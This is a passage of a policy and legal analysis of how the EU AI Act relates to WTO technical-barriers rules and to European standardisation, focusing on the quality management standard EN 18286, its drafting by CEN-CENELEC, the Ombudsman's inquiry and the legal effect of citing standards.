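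In practice, governments have mostly stopped contesting the point. South Korea once argued in the WTO committee that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the services treaty, and China said that questions about cross-border data transfers fell outside the agreement. Lachmann finds no recent objections like these, and the EU did not raise one when China complained about the AI Act. This suggests that large AI regulators accept the committee as a place to discuss their rules, but their conduct there would not bind a panel. Members still disagree about which WTO rules apply to digital trade, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and some have turned to separate digital trade agreements.

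A panel might decide that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a "relevant" standard for a law on the safety of AI systems, because it covers the management of organisations, while the trade agreement covers products and the processes for making them. The EU would then have had no duty to use it in the AI Act. But a country that made the standard compulsory for importers might not earn the presumption, even though it had copied an international text.

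### Fundamental rights as a reason to depart

Article 2.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lists several legitimate aims: national security, preventing deception, and protecting human health or safety, animals, plants and the environment. It does not mention fundamental rights, which the AI Act also protects, but the words "inter alia" show that the list is open. In a dispute over an EU ban on seal products, a panel accepted in 2013 that addressing public moral concern about animal welfare was a legitimate aim under the agreement. The Appellate Body later set aside the panel's findings under the agreement because it did not accept that the ban was a technical regulation. The case is therefore a weak precedent, but judges who accepted moral concern about animal welfare would probably also accept concern about people whom a hiring algorithm treats unfairly.

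The omission has a more definite effect on the presumption in Article 2.5, which covers only the aims that the agreement names explicitly. A rule against discriminatory AI could copy an international standard word for word and still not qualify for the presumption, unless its defenders tied it to a named aim such as safety.

If Europe departs from an international standard to protect rights, *EC–Sardines* puts the burden on the complainant to show that the standard was an effective and appropriate way of protecting those rights. That would be hard with ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no required level of safety or fairness for a product. Europe would still have to avoid restricting trade more than necessary, because Article 2.2 also applies to aims it does not list. A complainant could propose a less restrictive rule that protected people equally well.

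Developing countries have more freedom. Under Article 12.4, they should not have to use international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. An African regulation that replaced an expensive audit with a simpler local check would be easier to defend than the same rule in Europe. A company from the region would still have to meet European rules to sell its AI system in Europe.

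### Trade concerns about AI rules

Most disagreements about technical rules never reach a panel. A government raises a "specific trade concern" in the committee, normally with at least 14 days' notice to the WTO's staff and the other government. The other government replies and other members can join in, but the committee issues no ruling. By late 2025, members had raised 886 such concerns since the WTO began, according to Lachmann. They had brought 57 disputes citing the agreement, 11 of which produced findings under it.

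China raised a concern about the proposed AI Act that made eight points, one of which was that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. This answer is politically sensible but legally weaker if the OECD is not an international standards body. ISO/IEC 22989 would be a better reference, because the trade agreement's definition of a standard covers terminology. China later dropped its request for a new definition. Lachmann concludes that the discussion had little influence on the Act, since the final definition remained broad, and that the EU explained its law to others without taking their input.

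AI rules elsewhere have drawn less attention in the committee than the AI Act, and many concerns about digital products involve cybersecurity. Members raised their concern about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, often by referring to their earlier statements. Three members account for much of the activity. China raised 14 of the 16 digital concerns about EU measures that Lachmann counted up to the summer of 2025, and the United States raised the other two. Smaller developing countries hardly took part, although their companies also have to adapt to the rules of large markets.

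The small number of disputes could mean that discussion resolves problems, or that governments find litigation too slow and costly. Lachmann's evidence on digital products favours the second explanation, at least for measures that governments regard as politically important. The committee remains busy, discussing 79 trade concerns on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

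### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

On the scale of obligation, precision and delegation, the trade agreement used to rate high on delegation, because panels and the Appellate Body could interpret its vague terms and rule against governments. But the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void". Mail & Guardian reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, for the 102nd time. The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United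 States* (2026).

Some members have set up a substitute. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, they agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning. The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) notes that China and the EU helped set it up in 2020. If China took its complaint about the AI Act to a panel, either side could appeal and the case could still end in a binding decision.

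The United States has not joined the arrangement, so if it won a panel ruling against the AI Act, the EU could legally block the ruling by appealing. The United States could do the same if the EU won a ruling against an American AI rule. Indonesia, the largest country in ASEAN, had also not joined as of November 2026. A panel ruling can still take effect if the losing side does not appeal, and members adopted panel reports this way in five disputes in the two years to March 2026.

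A final ruling against an AI law would require the losing government to bring it into line with trade rules, but would not itself strike the law down. If the government doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Only governments can start a case, so an AI company that believes a regional standard unfairly shuts it out has to persuade its own government to complain, and that government may have other priorities in its relations with the region.

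## Writing a regional standard where the international one falls short

Trade rules let a region depart from an international standard that would not achieve the region's aims. Europe judged that ISO/IEC 42001 fell short and wrote its own standard, EN 18286, to support the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning the procedures, roles and records a company uses to ensure its products meet requirements. EN 18286 sets out what that system must contain. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

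CEN also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in 2026, so European companies now have two AI management standards. They share much of their structure but have different purposes.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk in terms of uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act's definition covers harm to other people. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*).

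The two definitions can lead a company to opposite decisions. Suppose a company's software ranks 100,000 job applicants a year and ranks 200 of them too low because of a disability. Few of them will learn why they got no interview. If the company expects complaints to cost it €20,000 and a fix to cost €100,000, it could reasonably accept the risk when judging by its own objectives. Under the Act, the harm is that 200 people lost a fair chance at a job, and the company's savings do not reduce it.

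ISO/IEC 42001 offers those applicants some protection. It requires a company to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, and the company can make fairness one of its objectives. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the protection depends on its priorities.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and argued that European standards should address risks to individuals from specific products. They suggested that a new European standard could still refer to the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

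The European Commission later assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 by itself and found it unsuitable. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system. Its AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

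### What Article 17 requires

ISO 9001, the quality management standard for any industry, was another possible starting point. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare Article 17 with both ISO standards in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certifier BSI. The table shows their comparison, with the matching clauses of EN 18286.

| Article 17 requirement | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
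| Strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | No match | No match | 4.4 |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Generic rules for developing products | Rules for processes, with a choice of controls | 8.3.2.1 and 8.4 |
| Data management | No match | Annex A.7, with a choice of controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | No match | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
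| Reporting of serious incidents | No match | No match | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | No match | No match | 7.3.3 |

BSI sells training and audits for these standards, so it gains if companies need more than one of them. However, the Commission also concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of Article 17, as does the trade unions' newsletter on AI standards.

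Data management is one example of this gap. Article 17 requires a provider to have procedures for every operation it performs on data before marketing a system, including collection, labelling, storage, filtering and retention. ISO 9001 has no comparable rule. ISO/IEC 42001 lists data controls in an annex, but a company selects the ones it considers necessary and explains why it left out the others. The company with the hiring software might decide it needs no control on where its training data came from, because it bought the data from a reputable supplier. If the auditor accepted that reason, the company could keep its certificate.

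Smith notes that a standard supporting the AI Act may not let providers decide arbitrarily, for example by selecting from a list of controls. Clause 8.5 of EN 18286 therefore requires data management procedures. It does not settle whether the data represents disabled applicants well enough, which is a matter for a separate standard on datasets that the committee has not yet finished.

CEN could have adopted a modified version of ISO/IEC 42001. But changing the definition of risk would have altered the meaning of most of its planning clauses, and the committee would still have had to add the missing rules on incidents, authorities and individual systems. With so much of the text changed, companies would have gained little from the link to the original.

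### What EN 18286 contains

Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 of EN 18286 cover the organisation, including management responsibility, planning, staff competence and improvement. Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 here, so a company certified to that standard has already done much of this work. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from conception to retirement, and their closest model is ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. An auditor would want evidence for each system as well as the company's general procedures.

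EN 18286 also uses "quality" to mean fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO's vocabulary it is the degree to which something fulfils the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A hiring tool that satisfied every employer who bought it but discriminated unlawfully against applicants would therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286.

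This definition limits the standard's use outside its intended market. The standard covers providers of AI systems, whatever their size or location, but Article 17 binds only providers of high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses at other companies, and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, including those on compliance strategy and on monitoring systems after sale, would mean little at those companies. They could still use the standard to organise their work, but customers would learn little from a certificate about quality as the standard defines it.

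Providers can scale the system to their size, because the Act requires the standard to be proportionate. The committee included no separate rules for small companies, though Smith reports that its members tried to avoid requirements unsuited to them. Companies in sectors such as medical devices can build the new requirements into the quality systems they already have. In addition to the annex on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard has one that matches its structure to that of ISO 9001.

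### From request to approval

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked them to deliver standards by 30 April 2025 in ten areas: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

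The work went slowly. According to the JRC, committee members struggled to agree on which projects to start and what each should cover. The project for EN 18286 was approved only in October 2024, about six months before the deadline for the whole set. In February 2025, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together.

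The 2023 request was based on the proposal for the Act, so the European Commission also needed to update it. It circulated the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) in January 2025 and adopted the final request in June. The new request replaced the old one and requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

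The April deadline had already passed when the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025. They agreed on exceptional measures, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

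EN 18286, the quality standard, was further along than the others and apparently not one of the six. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner organisations, including consumer, trade union and equality bodies, could comment alongside the national members. CEN approved the standard on 12 July 2026. It probably went through the full procedure, because the BSI presentation mentions a final draft, which normally goes to a formal vote, and the almost six months between the end of the enquiry and approval left time for that vote.

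The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, which would have given companies a few weeks to adjust. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making that date depend on when standards and other support were available. According to Naderi and colleagues, the requirements now apply from December 2027 to uses such as biometrics, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside assessment. The delay gives companies more time to apply EN 18286 and the committee more time to finish the other standards.

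### The companion standards

EN 18286 requires a provider to have a process for managing risk, data and testing, but other standards will supply most of the detail. The table combines the committee's timetable from the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) with the later account in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

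| Draft | Subject | Articles of the Act | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Working draft in early 2026, after more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Working draft in early 2026; enquiry planned for 23 January |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical details of logging | 12 | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
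| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft in early 2026; enquiry planned for 11 February |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and management of datasets | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Working draft in early 2026, under revision after a Commission review |

The Irish law firm Arthur Cox described EN 18286 in its *Horizon Scanner* bulletin of 2 December 2026 as the first standard the Commission had cited in support of the Act. Naderi and colleagues had still listed its main companion standards as drafts that July. For now, a company can follow a finished standard for its quality system but has to work out for itself how the Act's rules on data or robustness apply to its products.

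The logging standard in the table is an ISO/IEC project that Europe is following in parallel, which shows that the committee does not reject all international work. A list of the events a system should record raises few disagreements about values. Similarly, the JRC thought that an international classification of transparency information could be a basis for European rules, provided it covered risks to individuals and society.

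### Company influence in the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and ensure a more balanced membership.

The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official statistics. The category of independent experts could include consultants who work for AI companies, which is why the complainant wanted to know who their clients were. A count of members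 is also a poor measure of who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting.

Some facts support the Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The EU pays for some of this participation through grants for all the organisations' work on standards, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the unions. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

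It also defends the role of industry. Companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude the providers of AI systems. This is a good argument against copying those rules in full, but the Commission could ask experts to disclose their employers without excluding anyone. It says only that someone would have to assess how disclosing the membership would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

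### The shortened procedure

Several members of JTC 21 objected to the October 2025 measures. They warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The accelerated drafts include those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the topics on which the committee had found it hardest to agree.

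CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The drafting group would send each text to its working group for final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission also agreed to check each draft before its enquiry to catch legal defects early.

Members lose only a yes-or-no vote on the final text. The more serious change is that, under the October decision, the committee would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. If a disability organisation found a serious flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry, companies might have to use the flawed text until the revision appeared.

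### Vague terms and questions of rights

Tamponi and colleagues criticise the planned standards on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults but sets no measurements or thresholds. When they wrote, the EU had adopted one international document on robustness, a technical report that surveys test methods for neural networks.

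Two systems that detect disease in medical images using the same type of neural network show why a general standard may not be enough. Researchers tested one, which looks for kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. Other researchers trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how far performance fell, but a system could pass either test and fail the other. A standard that only required "appropriate" robustness tests would let the provider choose between them.

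Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a public collection of test methods that experts keep up to date. The JRC accepts that general standards cannot prescribe a measure or threshold for every system, but it expects them to give clear criteria for choosing measures, with specific standards added where necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both general and precise enough. They wrote before the committee had finished its draft on accuracy and robustness, so their criticism applies to its plans.

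AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks through other software with little human involvement, raise similar doubts. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that concluded the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They note that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is, but that the most detailed research on attacks against agents arrived too late for the cybersecurity draft. They also argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, whatever the standards contain, if its behaviour changes in ways its provider cannot trace.

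More precise standards would raise a different objection. Setting an acceptable difference in error rates between men and women is partly a judgement about equality, which a technical committee has no democratic mandate to make. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says that CEN and CENELEC will have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

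The Commission answers that the legislature has already set the essential requirements, and that Commission officials check whether a standard meets them before citing it. Under their checklist, a standard should not interpret legal requirements. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it. These checks can stop a standard that falls below the Act's requirements, but they are less useful when several thresholds would comply with the Act and someone has to choose one.

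EN 18286 mostly avoids this difficulty because it prescribes procedures and sets no fairness thresholds. The standards on bias and accuracy will face it more directly. The committee can set the thresholds, and so make the judgements about rights itself, or leave both to providers, who would have to document their reasons. Either choice will draw criticism, but a published threshold at least gives courts and equality bodies something specific to challenge.

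### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission questions about its oversight of the standards (Anjinho, 2025). The complaint relied partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

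The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work. It said that seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for the Act, follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the committee and comment on drafts but don't write them.

The Commission was less forthcoming about documents. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafted EN 18286. The Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed the affiliations. It also told the Ombudsman that five officials in one unit can open the committee's folders online, so part of the refusal seems to depend on a distinction between having access to a document and holding it. The online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and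 a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission also argued that the 2024 judgment covers a standard only after citation. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Under this reading of the judgment, which may be fair, the public can obtain the text in time to influence it only through the enquiry.

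In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies.

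The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. She repeated the request publicly two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

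The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow its suggestions. The Commission has cited EN 18286, so under its own reading of the 2024 judgment it must now disclose the standard's text on request. The minutes that would show which companies and organisations argued for each clause are still not public.

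## How citation in law gives a voluntary standard legal effect

The Commission has to disclose EN 18286 because it has cited the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the provider as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers can ignore the standard, but then they have to show by other means that they comply, and for some AI systems they also have to pay an outside assessor.

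### From request to market surveillance

The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that support a particular law, and they may refuse. Once they have drafted and approved a standard, the Commission checks it against the request and the law. It can cite the whole standard, cite it with a restriction that excludes a weak part, or decline to cite it.

A citation takes the form of a Commission decision. For EN 18286, the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN approved the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The tracker lists the standard as "in force" in all 27 member states, a term better suited to a law, since the decision did not require any company to change what it does.

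A standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited. In *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), BSI told customers on 23 July that the British edition provided a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but the Commission did not cite the standard until almost twelve weeks later.

After applying the standard, a provider assesses its system against the Act, writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. National market surveillance authorities can then demand the documentation, test the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If an authority questions the quality management of a company that sells hiring software, the company can point to its records under EN 18286. The authority then has to show that the company did not follow the standard or that the standard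 falls short of the Act. In the second case, the Commission has to consider restricting or withdrawing the citation.

Some systems come under the Commission's own AI Office instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, gives the office exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system, impose fines, and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. In these cases, the Commission therefore enforces the law as well as requesting and approving the standards. A company that had followed a cited standard would have a good defence, because the Commission had already found the standard sufficient.

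### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

Harmonised standards carry an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches their clauses to provisions of the law. Following a clause creates a presumption of conformity only if the annex links that clause to a legal requirement.

The Commission asked for EN 18286 to support Article 17, on quality management. The standard's annex covers that article but not the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15, which include risk, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission has not yet cited any of the companion standards for those requirements.

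This is a large omission in practice. Suppose the hiring-software company has a sound procedure for checking its training data, and its staff follow it, but the data still contains very few disabled applicants. The company could rely on EN 18286 to show that it had the procedure Article 17 requires. An authority could still find that the data breached Article 10, and the standard would be no defence. BSI's phrase "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" was therefore too broad as well as too early.

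The standard also does not help employers who use the software, because Article 17 applies to providers. Employers have separate duties, such as assigning people to oversee the system.

### Article 17 and the wording of Article 40

There is some doubt whether the citation creates a presumption even for Article 17. Article 40(1) says that high-risk systems which conform to cited standards are presumed to meet "the requirements set out in Section 2" of Chapter III, as far as the standards cover them. Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, the quality management duty, is in Section 3 with the other obligations of providers.

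On a literal reading, then, EN 18286 is a cited standard that carries no presumption of conformity. The European Commission gave this reading some support when it revised its request to the standards bodies, describing the presumption as covering "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". Article 41, which provides a substitute for missing standards, also refers to Section 2 and does not mention Article 17, so the limit seems less likely to be a drafting mistake.

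In 2026, Parliament and the Council amended only the second paragraph of Article 40. They added a duty for the Commission to request, without undue delay, standards or similar documents that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and the EU's product laws. The new wording mentions a presumption of conformity for Section 3 as well as Section 2, so the legislators evidently believed that a standard could create a presumption for quality management too. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the joint standards should build on those already cited under the Act.

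The addition is meant to reduce duplicate work for medical device makers. Article 17(3) already lets them combine their quality systems for the device and the AI. A joint standard would let one set of documents count under both laws and might spare them a second audit.

EU courts interpret a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and here context and purpose both favour a presumption of conformity. The Commission requested a quality management standard, checked it against Article 17 and cited it under the AI Act, which would have been pointless if citation had no effect. The literal argument against a presumption is still reasonable, because the legislature left the first paragraph of Article 40 unchanged when it was working on that Article. A court would probably accept the presumption, but a cautious company should keep evidence that it meets each item of Article 17.

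If the literal reading won, the company would have to prove compliance, but it could still use its records under EN 18286 as proof. An authority would find it awkward to reject a method that the Commission had examined and approved.

### What happens to a provider that ignores the standard

Ignoring a cited standard is not an offence. The provider must describe in its technical documentation the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, and keep that documentation for ten years after it puts the AI system on the market. Its quality system must also set out how it will comply where it does not apply the standards in full. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for instance, could keep its certified management system and write its own procedures for the parts of Article 17 the certificate doesn't cover, such as reporting serious incidents.

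The penalty applies only if the solution falls short of the law. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's 7% maximum applies only to banned practices.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it follows the standards. The rule is different for biometric systems, which include those that identify people remotely by their faces, sort people by sensitive traits or recognise emotions. Under Article 43(1), a provider of such a system may assess itself only if it has applied cited standards or the Commission's substitute for them. If it has not, or has applied only part of a standard, a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state, must examine its quality system and technical documentation.

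| Type of system | Provider applies the cited standards in full | Provider uses its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and similar uses | Self-assessment | Self-assessment, with a detailed description of the solution |
| Biometric systems | Choice of self-assessment or notified body | Notified body |
| AI in products whose own law allows self-assessment to makers that follow standards | Self-assessment, if standards cover all of Section 2 | Notified body |

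The last row could affect a toy maker, because EU toy law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow cited standards for every safety requirement. The 2026 amendment confirms that adding AI does not by itself force such a manufacturer to hire a notified body. However, the manufacturer may assess its own product only if it has also applied cited standards, or their substitute, for all the AI requirements in Section 2.

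Nobody could satisfy that condition at the moment, because EN 18286 covers none of Section 2 and the companion standards that will cover it are overdue. If the duties applied today, even a developer of face-recognition software that followed every available standard would have no choice but to use a notified body. Providers of biometric systems therefore have a strong interest in seeing the remaining standards finished and cited before their duties begin.

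### Common specifications as the fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do too little to address fundamental rights. It cannot do so if it has already cited a standard for the same requirements or expects to cite one within a reasonable period. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft specifications.

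A provider that follows common specifications gains the same presumption as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 does not require this of providers that depart from harmonised standards, so common specifications are slightly more binding than the standards they stand in for. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

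The standards bodies missed their first deadline, April 2025, by a wide margin, which met one of the conditions for common specifications. The Commission still has not adopted any for high-risk systems. It could hardly have claimed that no standards were coming, because CEN and CENELEC were promising them for late 2026. Writing common specifications would also have required many of the same experts who were already struggling to agree in the committee.

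One argument for using the power more readily is that governments would then vote on judgements about equality, which a private committee has no democratic mandate to make. This argument is strongest for the standards on bias and accuracy. However, rules that the Commission wrote under pressure might be technically poor, and companies selling worldwide would have to reconcile another text with the international ones.

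### Late standards and the amended timetable

The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to uses such as hiring and biometrics from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from a year later. These dates did not depend on standards. Providers could have complied using their own solutions, as Articles 40 and 43 allow.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of the duties to standards. The duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, or twelve months after for products, and no later than a final date in each case. Parliament and the Council removed the link and kept the final dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

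The European Parliament and Council gave several reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications and guidance were all late, and some governments had not set up the authorities that were to enforce the Act. The original date might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

Even so, the episode shows how much a law written in general terms depends on its standards in practice. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and as much resilience to errors as possible. Without a standard, each provider would have had to guess how much was enough, and 27 sets of authorities might have reached different answers. The legislature preferred to wait, so a private committee with no power over the Act's timetable in effect delayed duties under the Act by 16 months.

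This gives large companies an incentive to delay, because they supply many of the experts who write the standards and gain time when the work is slow. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the drafting. Fixed dates partly remove the incentive, because if the standards are late again, companies will have to meet the duties without a presumption of conformity. Under the Commission's proposal, late standards would have postponed the duties automatically, up to the final dates. The legislature can still grant another delay, as it did in 2026, and companies may count on one.

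The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. To qualify, a provider needs to have lawfully sold only one unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Most AI providers update their products often, so many may soon lose the exemption, but it is unclear which updates count as significant design changes.

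The 2026 law exempts industrial machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. Until AI standards for machinery are cited, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation. A standard can therefore have legal effect under a law that its drafters were not asked to support.

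### Standards in the EU's courts

In *Fra.bo* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods, which normally bind governments, applied to standard-setting and certification by DVGW, a private German association. DVGW set a standard for copper water-pipe fittings and certified products against it. After a dispute about tests, it cancelled the certificate of Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer. German law presumed that certified fittings were fit for use, and without a certificate the company could hardly sell its fittings in Germany.

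The case suggests that a private body whose approval controls access to a market can't use its rules to shut out foreign products without justification. It concerned a national standard and a national law, so it does not directly settle the position of CEN and CENELEC. The ruling could apply to an AI certifier if a member state's law made its certificate the only realistic way to sell there.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after it found that stone under the floors of a Dublin youth centre had swollen and damaged the building. Their contract referred to an Irish version of a harmonised standard for aggregates. The Court of Justice ruled that it had the power to interpret the standard because a cited harmonised standard is "part of the law of the Union" (quoted in Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*). It reasoned that the Commission requests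 such standards and supervises their drafting, and that citation gives them legal effects.

The same judgment limited those effects. The presumption did not require the Irish courts to find the stone fit for its purpose under the contract, and the parties could prove its quality by methods other than those in the standard. So the provider of a hiring tool could meet EN 18286 and still lose a contract claim to a customer who showed that the tool didn't do what the contract promised.

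### Free access to cited standards

If cited standards are part of the law, people may reasonably expect to read them without paying. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in consumer goods. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on legal certainty, the rule of law and openness, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). Access also affects whether people can rebut the presumption of conformity in practice, since they need to know what the standard requires of a product to challenge it.

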